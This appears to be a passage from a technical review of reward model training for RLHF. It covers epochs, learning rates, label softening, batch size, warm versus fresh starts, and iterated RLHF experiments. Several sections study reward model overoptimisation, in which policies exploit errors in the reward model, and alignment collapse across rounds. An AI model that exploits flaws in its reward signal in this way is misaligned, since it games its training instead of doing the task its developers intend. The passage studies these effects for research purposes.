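With a fixed label, one epoch improves the model's prediction, and a second epoch cancels the improvement. By the tenth epoch, the prediction is far worse than if the model had never been trained on the label, although the loss on that training label has fallen from 0.47 after one epoch to 0.10.

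The remedy is to update the labels as well as the network. After each epoch, every label y moves part of the way towards the network's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β)y + βσ(d), with β between 0 and 1.

The example uses β = 0.5. After the first epoch, the gap is 0.50 and the predicted probability is 0.62, so the label falls from 1 to 0.81. In the second epoch, the gap widens by 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 instead of 0.38. The label and the prediction soon meet, and the gap stops growing. A pair with many judgements produces many updates in each epoch, so the network can approach the correct gap before the labels have moved far. The method therefore mainly limits the gap for pairs with few judgements. It did better than ordinary training in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

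The best number of epochs in this example depends on the step size. If each update were half as large, the gap would be 0.25 after one epoch and 0.47 after two, and the loss on a new judgement would be lowest after the second epoch. The example also leaves out the main reason to train for longer. A real network uses the same weights for every pair, so another pass can strengthen features that help it judge responses it has never seen. Only testing can show whether this benefit outweighs the overfitting.

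### Three epoch counts at three learning rates

Malik and colleagues ran such a test while developing a reward model benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In their main comparison of settings, they started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model already trained to follow instructions, and trained on 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The table gives average scores on the benchmark.

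| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch added about three points at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest rate each extra epoch lowered the score by about three. Malik and colleagues conclude that training for more than one epoch can sometimes help. They report the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these models were trained for two epochs.

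Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. One epoch at the lowest rate has a product of 1 millionth, and that model scored 57.2. Three epochs at the lowest rate and one at the middle rate both have a product of 3 millionths, and both models scored 60.0. The score peaks at 63.5 for a product of 6 millionths, then falls to 61.9 at 9, 55.6 at 20 and 49.8 at 60. This fits the worked example, in which smaller steps allow more passes. It also suggests that advice to train for one epoch should specify a learning rate.

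Nine models are too few to establish the pattern. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs that scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a difference of a point may be due to chance. The number of epochs mattered less with other data or another base model. Models trained on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons scored 65.6, 66.7 and 66.1 after one, two and three epochs, and models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 63.4, 63.7 and 62.2 after the same numbers of epochs. The researchers dropped the third epoch from their later experiments but kept the second.

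The source of the labels may also matter. Ouyang and colleagues used human labellers, who often disagree, while a single AI judge is probably more consistent. The reward model would then have less label noise to memorise in a second epoch. However, it could still learn the judge's systematic mistakes, and validation on labels from the same judge would not reveal them.

### What overfitting does to the policy

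Malik and colleagues tested some of these reward models in best-of-16 sampling, where a fixed language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They also used the reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The table gives average scores on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The two methods used different sets of tasks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

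| Reward model training | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003, 1 epoch | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 0.000003, 1 epoch, another run | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 0.000001, 2 epochs | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 0.000001, 3 epochs | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 0.00002, 1 epoch | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 0.00002, 3 epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The most overtrained reward model was clearly the worst at picking responses, but the policy trained against it did about as well as the others. All six policies improved on the starting model's score of 54.1 by five to seven points. Malik and colleagues conclude that several epochs do not in themselves harm the policy. But they report the best intermediate checkpoint from several PPO configurations, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation. The difference might have been larger if they had trained for a fixed number of steps.

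The initial checkpoint had a larger effect on PPO than any of these settings. Three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 69.4 and 72.9 on the benchmark, higher than any in the table, but the Tulu policy reached only 54.5 to 56.4 when trained with them. The researchers recommend basing the reward model on a model from the same lineage as the policy. A team that starts fresh each round therefore has a reason not to switch to whichever pretrained model currently makes the most accurate reward model.

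Malik and colleagues also compared starting points from the same model lineage. With both sets of training data combined, the best reward models based on successive stages of Tulu 3 scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7, while the best based on the raw pretrained Llama model scored 64.9. Every starting point was a language model that had not yet been trained to score responses, so the comparison does not include a warm start from an earlier reward model.

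### Removing bad labels

If extra passes do harm because the network memorises bad labels, a team could remove those labels instead of limiting the passes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a filter in *RLBFF*, though their main reward model does not learn from comparisons. This model takes a prompt, a response and a principle such as clarity, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. Its reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

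The researchers extracted the principles from written feedback and kept those on which all three annotators had made a similar point. Their standard filter left 33,000 examples. A looser filter, which let in more opinions that the annotators did not share, left 95,000, but accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.8% on one benchmark and from 76.3% to 72.3% on another. A stricter filter left only 11,000 and also lowered both scores.

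Yes-or-no labels also limit the offset drift that a Bradley-Terry loss permits. Adding 3 points to the score of every response to a prompt would make this model predict "yes" too often and so increase its loss. Teams that use fixed score thresholds across prompts or rounds might therefore benefit from adding some yes-or-no labels to their comparisons, although Wang and colleagues did not test reward models over several rounds.

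Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a similar effect in a dataset that grew over time. They collected about a million comparisons in eight rounds and then millions more in a second, automated stage. In each round, they tested the current reward model on pairs whose labels people had checked, then retrieved similar new pairs, up to eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer for those it ranked correctly with high confidence. AI judges labelled the new pairs with the help of similar human-labelled examples.

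At several points they trained a reward model on everything collected so far, with and without this curation. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small initial dataset, while adding curated pairs steadily raised accuracy. In a separate test within the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. If most labels in new batches are unreliable, changing the number of epochs or the starting weights probably won't make those batches useful.

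### Batch size and the number of steps

Liu and colleagues also made an unusually large increase in batch size, from 256 comparisons per step in their early experiments to 10,240 for the final models, which trained on 26 million comparisons. The early experiments ran for one epoch with a linearly decaying learning rate, while the final models used a constant rate. Final performance did not change, and they estimate that the larger batch reduced training compute by about 35% because the models converged sooner. The learning rate schedule changed at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the batch size.

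For a fixed dataset and number of epochs, a larger minibatch means fewer steps:

| Source | Comparisons per step | Steps for 10,000 comparisons | Steps for 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, early runs | 256 | 40 | 391 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 600 | 17 | 167 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Up to 2,304 | 5 or more | 44 or more |
| Liu and colleagues, final runs | 10,240 | 1 | 10 |

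The row with 600 comparisons per step is from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Minibatches of the same size can still differ in how many prompts they cover. Aouad and colleagues drew all 600 comparisons from two prompts, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used 64 prompts per minibatch.

A larger minibatch gives a more reliable gradient but leaves fewer chances to use it. Suppose that, for one weight, the gradients of individual comparisons have mean s and standard deviation n. In a minibatch of B comparisons, the average gradient still has mean s, but its standard deviation falls to n/√B. Adam divides by √v, which is about n/√B when noise dominates, so each step moves the weight in the useful direction by about η × s√B / n. One pass over N comparisons takes N/B steps, for a total useful movement of

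(N/B) × η × s√B / n = N × η × s / (n√B).

Raising the batch size B from 256 to 10,240 comparisons reduces the weight's total movement by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, unless the learning rate also rises by a factor of √40. If the gradient is already reliable at the smaller batch size, Adam moves the weight by about η per step at either size, so the total movement falls by a factor of 40.

Liu and colleagues had 26 million comparisons, so they still had about 2,540 steps after enlarging the minibatch to 10,240. At that size, 100,000 comparisons would give about ten steps, and a round of 10,000 would not fill a single minibatch. Ten steps might be enough to adjust a warm-started reward model, but a fresh one also has to train a new scoring layer in that time. The finding that the larger minibatch does no harm therefore probably doesn't apply to small rounds.

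### How wide the range of learning rates is

Aouad and colleagues found that training worked at learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.00004, a twentyfold range. They describe this as consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' results, although those results covered changes of only 50%. They then compared 0.000002 with 0.00001 in trial runs on 75,000 comparisons, and the higher rate always gave the lower validation loss. In their main experiments, they held the higher rate constant, with no warm-up, and trained for one epoch with AdamW.

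Malik and colleagues' results suggest a narrower range. Their models did worse at a learning rate of 0.00002 than at 0.000003, even after one epoch. Model size is one likely reason, since they trained models with 8 billion parameters and Aouad and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Stiennon and colleagues also used a lower rate for their larger reward models. The difference may also come from the tests, because Aouad and colleagues measured validation loss on new prompts from the same collection, while Malik and colleagues used a benchmark that differs from the training data. A high rate could improve validation loss but harm benchmark performance.

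Aouad and colleagues also tested one-epoch training with noisy labels. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons in place of human judges. In one condition it always picked the response it scored higher, and in another it picked at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. In both conditions, the best true reward the trained models could achieve grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. One pass can therefore extract a useful signal even when a third of the labels contradict the judge's scores. They did not test whether a second epoch would help or hurt.

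### The same settings over ten rounds

Even at one epoch per round, a warm-started model that trains on all accumulated comparisons has made ten passes over the first batch by the end of round ten. We can only infer that this would cause overfitting, because the experiments on epochs above repeated a fixed dataset within one run. New comparisons added between passes might limit overfitting by correcting features that the network learned from bad labels.

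The problem could be large by the rough measure from Malik and colleagues' results, which multiplies the learning rate by the number of passes. At a rate of 0.000003, the first batch gets ten passes, for a total of 30 millionths, while the newest gets one, for a total of 3. The best score in their experiment came at 6. Cutting the rate to 0.0000006 would give the first batch 6 but the newest 0.6, which is less than in any of their runs. No single learning rate suits both batches, so the team would have to train on old comparisons less often. Capping the number of steps per round would reduce the total, but the imbalance would remain if comparisons were still drawn evenly from the whole collection.

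Fresh starts avoid this repetition, but the amount of training still grows with the dataset when the settings stay the same. With 10,000 new comparisons per round and minibatches of 256, a fresh model trained for one epoch takes 40 steps in round one and 391 in round ten. Longer training can widen the score gaps, so the scale of the rewards may drift between rounds even though every model started from the same checkpoint.

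Warm and fresh starts are equivalent if a team keeps the learning rate constant, makes one pass over each new batch, and carries over both the weights and Adam's running averages. After ten rounds, its model is the same, apart from rounding errors, as a fresh one trained for one pass over all the comparisons in order of arrival, provided no minibatch spans two rounds. The team loses only the chance to shuffle old and new comparisons together, which could matter because a model trained on the batches in order may forget what it learned from the early ones. The equivalence fails if the team lowers the learning rate at the end of each round or resets the averages.

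Softened labels could also limit the effect of repeated passes, but in a warm-started model they could preserve old mistakes. Suppose the old reward model wrongly scores output A 2 points below output B, and a new label correctly prefers A. With a fixed label and the same step size as in the earlier example, A overtakes B after three epochs. If the label moves halfway towards the prediction after each epoch, A's score settles about 0.5 below B's, and the model never corrects its mistake. A team could avoid this by keeping new labels fixed for their first few passes and softening only the old ones. Zhu and colleagues designed the method for repeated epochs on one dataset, so its use across rounds would need a separate test.

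The possible harm from repetition matters more in later rounds, because each new batch adds less. If Aouad and colleagues' √(log M) curve holds and each round brings 10,000 comparisons, the second batch adds about seven times as much reward as the tenth. A small loss from overfitting could then cancel the benefit of a late batch. But all their comparisons came from one fixed policy. When the policy changes between rounds, a new batch also exposes the reward model to outputs it has not seen, so late batches may be worth more than the curve implies.

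## Four simulated rounds with a fresh reward model each time

The assistant developers who retrained on all their labels did not measure what the older labels contributed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge and varied which comparisons the reward model trained on. They trained each round's reward model from the same base model, so their results show the value of accumulated data without a warm start.

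### The set-up

A gold reward model, a fixed network with 7 billion parameters that stands in for human judges, supplied both the labels and the measure of true quality. The reward models under test started from versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with only 70 or 160 million parameters, and each was given a new scoring layer. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model already trained to follow instructions.

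In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for RLHF research, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues' algorithm, as written, uses the same instructions every round with new responses. They trained the reward model for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, in minibatches of 32. The usual advice is to train for one epoch, which would have given the new scoring layer only about 31 steps on 1,000 comparisons. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

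The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001. Even at a KL divergence of 200 nats (units of natural logarithm) from the initial model, it reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty therefore did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, which suits a study of overoptimisation. But the policies moved much further from the initial model than many teams would allow. OpenAI's summarisation policies, for example, finished below 20 nats, although KL values from different models and tasks are only roughly comparable.

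### Keeping, sampling or discarding old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues tested three ways of building each round's training set. The step counts below follow from five epochs in minibatches of 32.

| Training set in round four | Comparisons from rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Optimiser steps |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 0, 0, 0, 1,000 | 156 |
| Fixed-size sample | About 250 from each | 156 |
| All batches concatenated | 1,000 from each | 625 |

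Concatenation gave the highest true reward, most clearly at KL values between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone. This order was already visible in round two. A version of the sample that used each instruction exactly once did slightly better still at 100 to 250 nats.

The latest-only results show that the choice of policy used to write the responses matters. The fourth-round reward model started from the same weights as the first-round one and trained for the same number of steps on the same number of comparisons. The planned difference was that its comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's true reward fell below zero, while the fourth-round policy's stayed positive. New comparisons therefore helped even without enlarging the dataset. However, this setting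 had only four seeds because compute was limited.

The advantage of concatenation probably comes more from the amount of data than from the mixture. The sample and the latest batch were the same size and differed only in mixture, and the models trained on them performed similarly. Wolf and colleagues also attribute the advantage to dataset size. But the concatenated model took four times as many optimiser steps, which could also explain the advantage. Training a model on 1,000 comparisons for 20 epochs would have helped to check this.

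All three methods require the same 4,000 labels over four rounds, and two of them leave most of those labels out of the final training set. Concatenation uses more compute, with 50,000 comparison passes in total instead of 20,000, but the difference is small compared with the compute used for policy training. In round four, the 70-million-parameter reward model processed 40,000 responses. If each PPO step used one minibatch of 32 responses, the policy, which is nearly six times as large, trained on 192,000 responses and also had to generate them. A warm start that skipped the old comparisons would have saved little compute here.

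The experiment may overstate how useful old comparisons are to a team that continues training from its latest policy. In the tests of data combination, Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its initial checkpoint at the start of every round. The policy therefore began each round by writing responses like those in the first batch, which the reward model still had to score accurately.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. With concatenation, the second batch doubles the dataset but the fourth adds only a third, so smaller gains are unsurprising. Wolf and colleagues describe an ideal end point, a "performatively stable" reward model, which would not change if a team optimised a policy against it, labelled the new outputs and retrained. Existing theory guarantees steady convergence to such a point only if small changes in the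 reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs, a condition PPO generally does not meet.

### Combining reward models across rounds

Information from earlier rounds can also reach the policy through the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared the latest reward model with three combinations. If R₁ to Rₖ are the reward models from k rounds and φ₁ to φₖ are their weights, the combinations are

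mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k

worst case: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

weight average: one model with weights (φ₁ + … + φₖ) / k.

Suppose four reward models score a response 0, 1, 0 and 7. Using only the latest model gives a reward of 7, the mean gives 2 and the lowest score gives 0. If the 7 is an error that the policy has learned to exploit, the mean and the lowest score both reduce the incentive to do so. But the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix each model's offset, so if one model scores everything far below the others, it alone determines the reward when the lowest score is used. The formula uses raw scores, so a team that adopted it would need to align the offsets first.

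With 70-million-parameter reward models, no combination did better than using the latest one alone. The 160-million-parameter models did better throughout, and the mean and the worst case gained the most from the extra size. By the fourth round, both approached the results of concatenating the data, but they require running every old reward model alongside the new one during policy training, so the computation grows with each round. Weight averaging avoids this extra computation but had no clear advantage over the mean.

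Of the methods in the experiment, weight averaging comes closest to carrying over a reward model's weights. But Wolf and colleagues trained each network from the base model before averaging them, and did not train the average further. The result therefore doesn't show whether starting from old weights would help or hinder a reward model learning a new batch.

### Comparing the distributions of scores

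Two reward models can give the same average score but differ on the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of the trained reward model's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 PPO steps.

They first standardised each model's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if the gold model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the trained model scores them 12, 14 and 16, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Standardising is reasonable because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which policies earn more reward.

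They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be two scores from the gold model, and b and b′ two from the trained model. A kernel k measures the similarity of two numbers, with a value of 1 if they are equal and values closer to 0 the further apart they are. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b).

If the two distributions match, scores are as similar between the models as within each one, and the discrepancy is zero. In all four rounds, the discrepancy fell at first but rose again at high KL values, with the fastest rise in the first round. The average scores alone did not show these mismatches.

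The two models can disagree on which responses are better even when the discrepancy is low, because the calculation ignores which response received which score. If the trained model gave the three responses above 16, 14 and 12 points, its ranking would be reversed, but the standardised distributions would still match. Training on the latest batch alone produced a consistently low discrepancy in the final round, yet concatenation led to higher true reward.

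Standardising also removes drift in the rewards' offset and scale, so the discrepancy cannot show whether fresh starts kept the rewards on a consistent scale from round to round.

### Policies that failed to recover

Wolf and colleagues also varied the policy's starting weights. Restarting from the initial supervised checkpoint every round was the most reliable choice, and they note that Anthropic did the same in its iterated training. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampling of comparisons but restarted from the initial checkpoint improved each round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's outputs becoming less varied after prolonged optimisation.

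They also tried starting each round from weights between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved the average from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover.

Only the policy kept its weights, so these results are not evidence against warm-starting reward models. A policy that has lost variety seldom samples the responses that would earn more reward, so it rarely learns from them. A reward model, by contrast, learns from labelled pairs whether or not it currently scores them well. A warm start could still harm it through overfitting or loss of plasticity, but those are different problems. If anything, the failed runs show that a fresh reward model is not enough to repair a damaged policy.

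Continuing the policy does not always fail. Ackermann and colleagues continued their policies through two or three stages, refitting the reward model between stages by reweighting old comparisons, and improved on ordinary PPO. Their KL coefficient of 0.05 was 500 times as large, which may have kept the policies from deteriorating as far.

### Whether a changing policy requires relearning

A theoretical argument seems to support fresh starts more directly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model depends on the policy that produced its training data, so it needs "complete relearning" when the policy changes between rounds. They instead propose a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. Developers could keep this model and update it with new data.

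One of their examples has three judges whose individual rankings are consistent but whose combined preferences form a cycle. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A preference model can represent this, but no set of single scores can. The best Bradley-Terry scores match each response's average probability of winning against the policy's own outputs, so they depend on what the policy writes:

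| What the policy writes | Best score for A minus best score for B |
|---|---|
| Almost only A and B, in equal shares | 0.69 |
| A, B and C in equal shares | 0 |
| Almost only C | −1.39 |

In the first row, nearly all informative comparisons are between A and B, so the scores reproduce A's two-thirds majority. In the last row, nearly all compare A or B with C, which usually beats A but loses to B. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most judges still prefer A to B.

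Munos and colleagues prove this dependence for unlimited data when no Bradley-Terry model can capture the preferences. Their reward model can give every response any score, so the problem comes from giving each response a single score. Ackermann and colleagues argue for the dependence in a different case, where human preferences do follow a Bradley-Terry model but the network cannot represent it exactly. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model can also depend on how the data were collected when data are limited or the network is imperfect.

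Both arguments show that the best reward model changes with the policy, so developers need to refit it, but neither requires discarding the old weights. In the three-response example, the loss is convex in the scores, and training to convergence reaches the same score gaps from any starting point. With only a few training steps, the better starting point depends on how far the best gaps have moved. If the best gap between A and B changes from 0.69 to −1.39, starting from equal scores is closer to the new gap than starting from the old solution. After a smaller change, such as from 0.69 to 0.50, the old solution is closer. In a large network, the starting weights can matter even after long training, as the image classifiers showed, but that is because of how networks train, not because the best reward model changes with the policy.

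Taken literally, the theory also favours comparisons from the current policy over a mixture of old and new ones. But Wolf and colleagues found that concatenating the batches worked better than using only the latest one. The proof assumes unlimited data, whereas they had 1,000 comparisons per round, and with so few, the benefit of extra examples can outweigh the harm from a slightly outdated mixture. Cycles cannot explain their results, because a gold model that gives each response a single score cannot produce cycles.

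Refitting does not always require new labels either, but the evidence for this is less clear than the overall results suggest. In one set of single-seed runs on summarisation, Ackermann and colleagues raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7% after two refits. Measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one raised it to 67.5% without any refit. The refits also reweighted the preference pairs only mildly, because each weight was raised to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy was e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write kept about 90% of its weight. The runs did not include a refit with equal weights, which would have shown whether the reweighting mattered.

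New labels can also fail to correct a reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that PPO treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's outputs will shape the next version. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the next reward model trains mainly on those responses. They argue that this can reinforce the errors. In their experiments with small networks, reinforcement was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where larger reward models did better, although even the smaller ones improved over the rounds.

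Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty that makes the policy account for its effect on the next reward model. Their theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and that training gets close to it between policy updates. Under those conditions, warm and fresh starts lead to the same reward model, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

### The missing warm start

To test warm starts, Wolf and colleagues' simulation would only need to start each reward model after the first from the previous round's weights. The table shows how much training each schedule would involve, with five epochs per round and minibatches of 32.

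| Schedule | Optimiser steps over four rounds | Passes over batch one in the final model's history | Passes over batch four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start, all comparisons | About 1,560 | 5 | 5 |
| Warm start, all comparisons | About 1,560 | 20 | 5 |
| Warm start, new batch only | 625 | 5 | 5 |

The first two schedules use the same data and compute, so comparing them would give the most direct answer. If the warm start did worse, the cause could be either the inherited weights or the 20 passes over the first batch. To separate these causes, the researchers could train another fresh model on all four batches shuffled together, with 20 passes over the first, 15 over the second, 10 over the third and five over the fourth. The third schedule would show how much a warm-started model forgets when it no longer trains on old comparisons.

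All these reward models should first train on the same stored comparisons. Otherwise, each would lead to a different policy, whose different responses would make the next round's datasets differ too. The researchers could then test the reward models on new pairs from the latest policy and measure the offset and scale of their raw scores on a fixed set of responses. Finally, they could train a policy from the same initial checkpoint against each reward model and compare true reward at equal KL values.

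They would also have to choose an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule for the reward model, since Wolf and colleagues list only the learning rate, minibatch size and number of epochs. They should report whether the warm start keeps the optimiser's running averages.

The experiment would need fairly little compute. A full four-round run took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100, and scoring its outputs with the gold model took another 18. Running eight seeds of one new condition would take about 424 hours, or 18 days, on a single A100. Comparing only the reward models on stored data would take much less time.

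## Google DeepMind's reward models updated after every batch of choices

Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model in each of four rounds, with 1,000 new comparisons per round. Two linked studies from Google DeepMind update the reward model after every 32 or 64 simulated choices, for more than a thousand updates in a run. Retraining from scratch on all the data that often would take so much computation that a team more or less has to keep the old weights. If a team collected 200,000 comparisons in batches of 64 and retrained from scratch after each batch, with one pass over everything so far, it would process about 313 million comparisons instead of 200,000.

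### Small networks on frozen features

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, studied how an agent should choose which pairs of responses to send to judges. In each round, the agent received 32 prompts. For each prompt, it sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and picked two to compare. A simulated judge built on the much larger Gemini Pro then chose one of the two at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities. The agent then updated its reward model, which helped it pick the next round's pairs.

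The reward model used Gemini Nano to convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units to convert that list into a score. Training changed only the small network. Gemini Nano, which also generated the agent's responses, stayed fixed, so repeated updates could not damage it. To answer a test prompt, the agent sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano and gave the one with the highest predicted reward. Picking the best of 100 moves the output distribution by at most about 3.6 nats (log 100 − 0.99), while Wolf and colleagues' policies moved by more than 200.

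The agents differed in how they picked the two responses:

- The passive agent took two at random.
- The Boltzmann agent favoured responses with a high predicted reward.
- The infomax agent used an ensemble of ten reward networks with different initial weights. It picked the pair for which their predicted preference probabilities varied most.
- The double Thompson sampling agent used the same kind of ensemble. It drew one network at random and took that network's favourite response, then kept drawing until another network favoured a different one. After 30 failed attempts it took the second response at random.

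New comparisons went into a buffer that held the latest 3,200, or 100 rounds' worth, close to the size of the original Atari label buffer. Each round ended with one or more Adam steps on random minibatches of 32 comparisons from the buffer.

Dwaracherla and colleagues' description strongly implies that each round continued from the previous round's weights, though they never say so. They write that each agent "updates" its reward model, and one of their settings had a single optimiser step per round. Even at the highest learning rate they tried, 0.0001, one Adam step would leave a newly initialised network almost untrained. They do not mention whether Adam's running averages carried over between rounds. If the averages were reset in the one-step setting, every step would move each weight by about the full learning rate.

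### Gradient steps per round

Dwaracherla and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001, and 1, 10 or 100 gradient steps per round. The same learning rate worked best in the main experiments and in separate tests of the uncertainty estimates. More steps helped the infomax agent, but too many made the other agents worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

Once the buffer is full, each minibatch draws 1% of it. A comparison stays in the buffer for 100 rounds, so training uses it, on average, as many times as there are steps per round. The first comparisons get more use because they initially share the buffer with few others.

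| Steps per round | Total steps after 40,000 comparisons | Average uses of a first-round comparison | Average uses of a later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 52 | 10 |
| 100 | 125,000 | 519 | 100 |

The sweep was therefore close to a test of 1, 10 and 100 epochs on a warm-started reward model. The imbalance between old and new data was small, since every comparison that arrived after the buffer had filled was used the same number of times on average. So repetition itself is the most likely cause of the overfitting, rather than extra passes over the oldest batches.

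The labels also contained plenty of noise that the networks could memorise. When the simulated judge labelled the same pair twice, its answers matched only 62% of the time on average. That is the rate expected for a pair where about 75% of judgements favour one response. Dwaracherla and colleagues consider this inconsistency similar to drawing each label from a different person.

They don't explain why infomax was the exception, but the reason may be how it selects pairs. It picks pairs on which the ensemble members' predictions differ, so the label gives some members a large correction. Double Thompson sampling often compares two good responses, and if they are nearly equal, the label is close to random. Repeated training on such labels would mostly fit noise. Training the same network on both agents' stored comparisons for equal numbers of steps would test this explanation.

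### A penalty that weakens as comparisons accumulate

The researchers also penalised the reward models' weights, weakening the penalty as the data grew. The penalty pulled a single network's weights towards zero, but pulled each network in the ensemble towards its own random initial weights, which helped keep the networks different from one another.

The rule follows from treating the penalty as fixed and the data as growing. Let n be the number of comparisons so far, ℓ the loss on one comparison, R the penalty and λ′ its constant strength. The full loss is

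(sum of ℓ over all n comparisons) + λ′R.

A minibatch contains only 32 of the n terms, so an estimate of the full loss has to scale them up:

(n/32) × (sum of ℓ over the minibatch) + λ′R.

Dividing everything by n/32 leaves the minimum in the same place and gives

(sum of ℓ over the minibatch) + (32λ′/n) × R.

In the last term, 32λ′/n is the strength the researchers used. For regularising towards the initial weights, they cite *Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, 2020), whose minibatch loss has the same structure. *Hypermodels for Exploration* interprets the penalty as a prior, a belief about the weights before any data arrive. Evidence should gradually outweigh this belief, and a penalty of constant strength in every minibatch would prevent that.

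A model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the weight equals the score gap between two responses, the penalty is the weight's square times a strength, and the comparisons favour some small gap. Near a gap of zero, the loss on each comparison has a curvature of about 0.25, and a penalty of strength 10 has a curvature of 20. With a fixed prior, the weight after n comparisons settles at a fraction 0.25n / (0.25n + 20) of the favoured gap. The table uses λ′ = 10, the middle of the five values the researchers tried between 0.1 and 1,000.

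| Comparisons so far | Penalty in each minibatch | Share of the favoured gap reached | Share reached if the penalty stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 29% | 29% |
| 3,200 | 0.1 | 98% | 29% |
| 40,000 | 0.008 | 99.8% | 29% |

A constant penalty that suits the first round would therefore limit the model permanently. Any team that tunes a weight penalty on a small first batch and keeps it for later rounds could have the same problem.

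The count n includes every comparison the agent has collected, even those that have left the buffer. After 40,000 comparisons, only 3,200 remain available for training. Counting only those would keep the penalty at 0.1, which is 12.5 times the 0.008 given by the full count. Using the full count makes sense if the carried-over weights still reflect the other 36,800 comparisons, which is further evidence of a warm start.

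But nothing in the loss ensures that they do. The penalty pulls the weights towards their initial values, not towards the previous round's, so newer comparisons can gradually overwrite what the network learned from the discarded ones. As the penalty weakens, the network can also overfit more easily to the latest 3,200 comparisons. Juliani and Ash found that penalising distance from the initial weights reduced loss of plasticity. If the penalty did so here, this protection would be weakest late in the run, after the longest chain of updates.

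### Why the win rates levelled off

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured each agent's win rate, the average probability that the simulated judge preferred its response to one from Gemini Nano. They used 2,048 test prompts and averaged over five random seeds. Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that the passive agent reached with 30,000, so the buffer had lost few or none of its comparisons by then. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses for comparison despite existing evidence that they were poor.

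Every agent's win rate appeared to level off. The researchers suggest that the reward model's capacity limited further improvement, but in a separate experiment, widening the hidden layers from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial gain. If capacity was the limit, the frozen features from Gemini Nano probably mattered more than the size of the small network. The network could also have levelled off partly because it forgot discarded comparisons or lost plasticity over 1,250 rounds. Training a fresh network on all 40,000 comparisons would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

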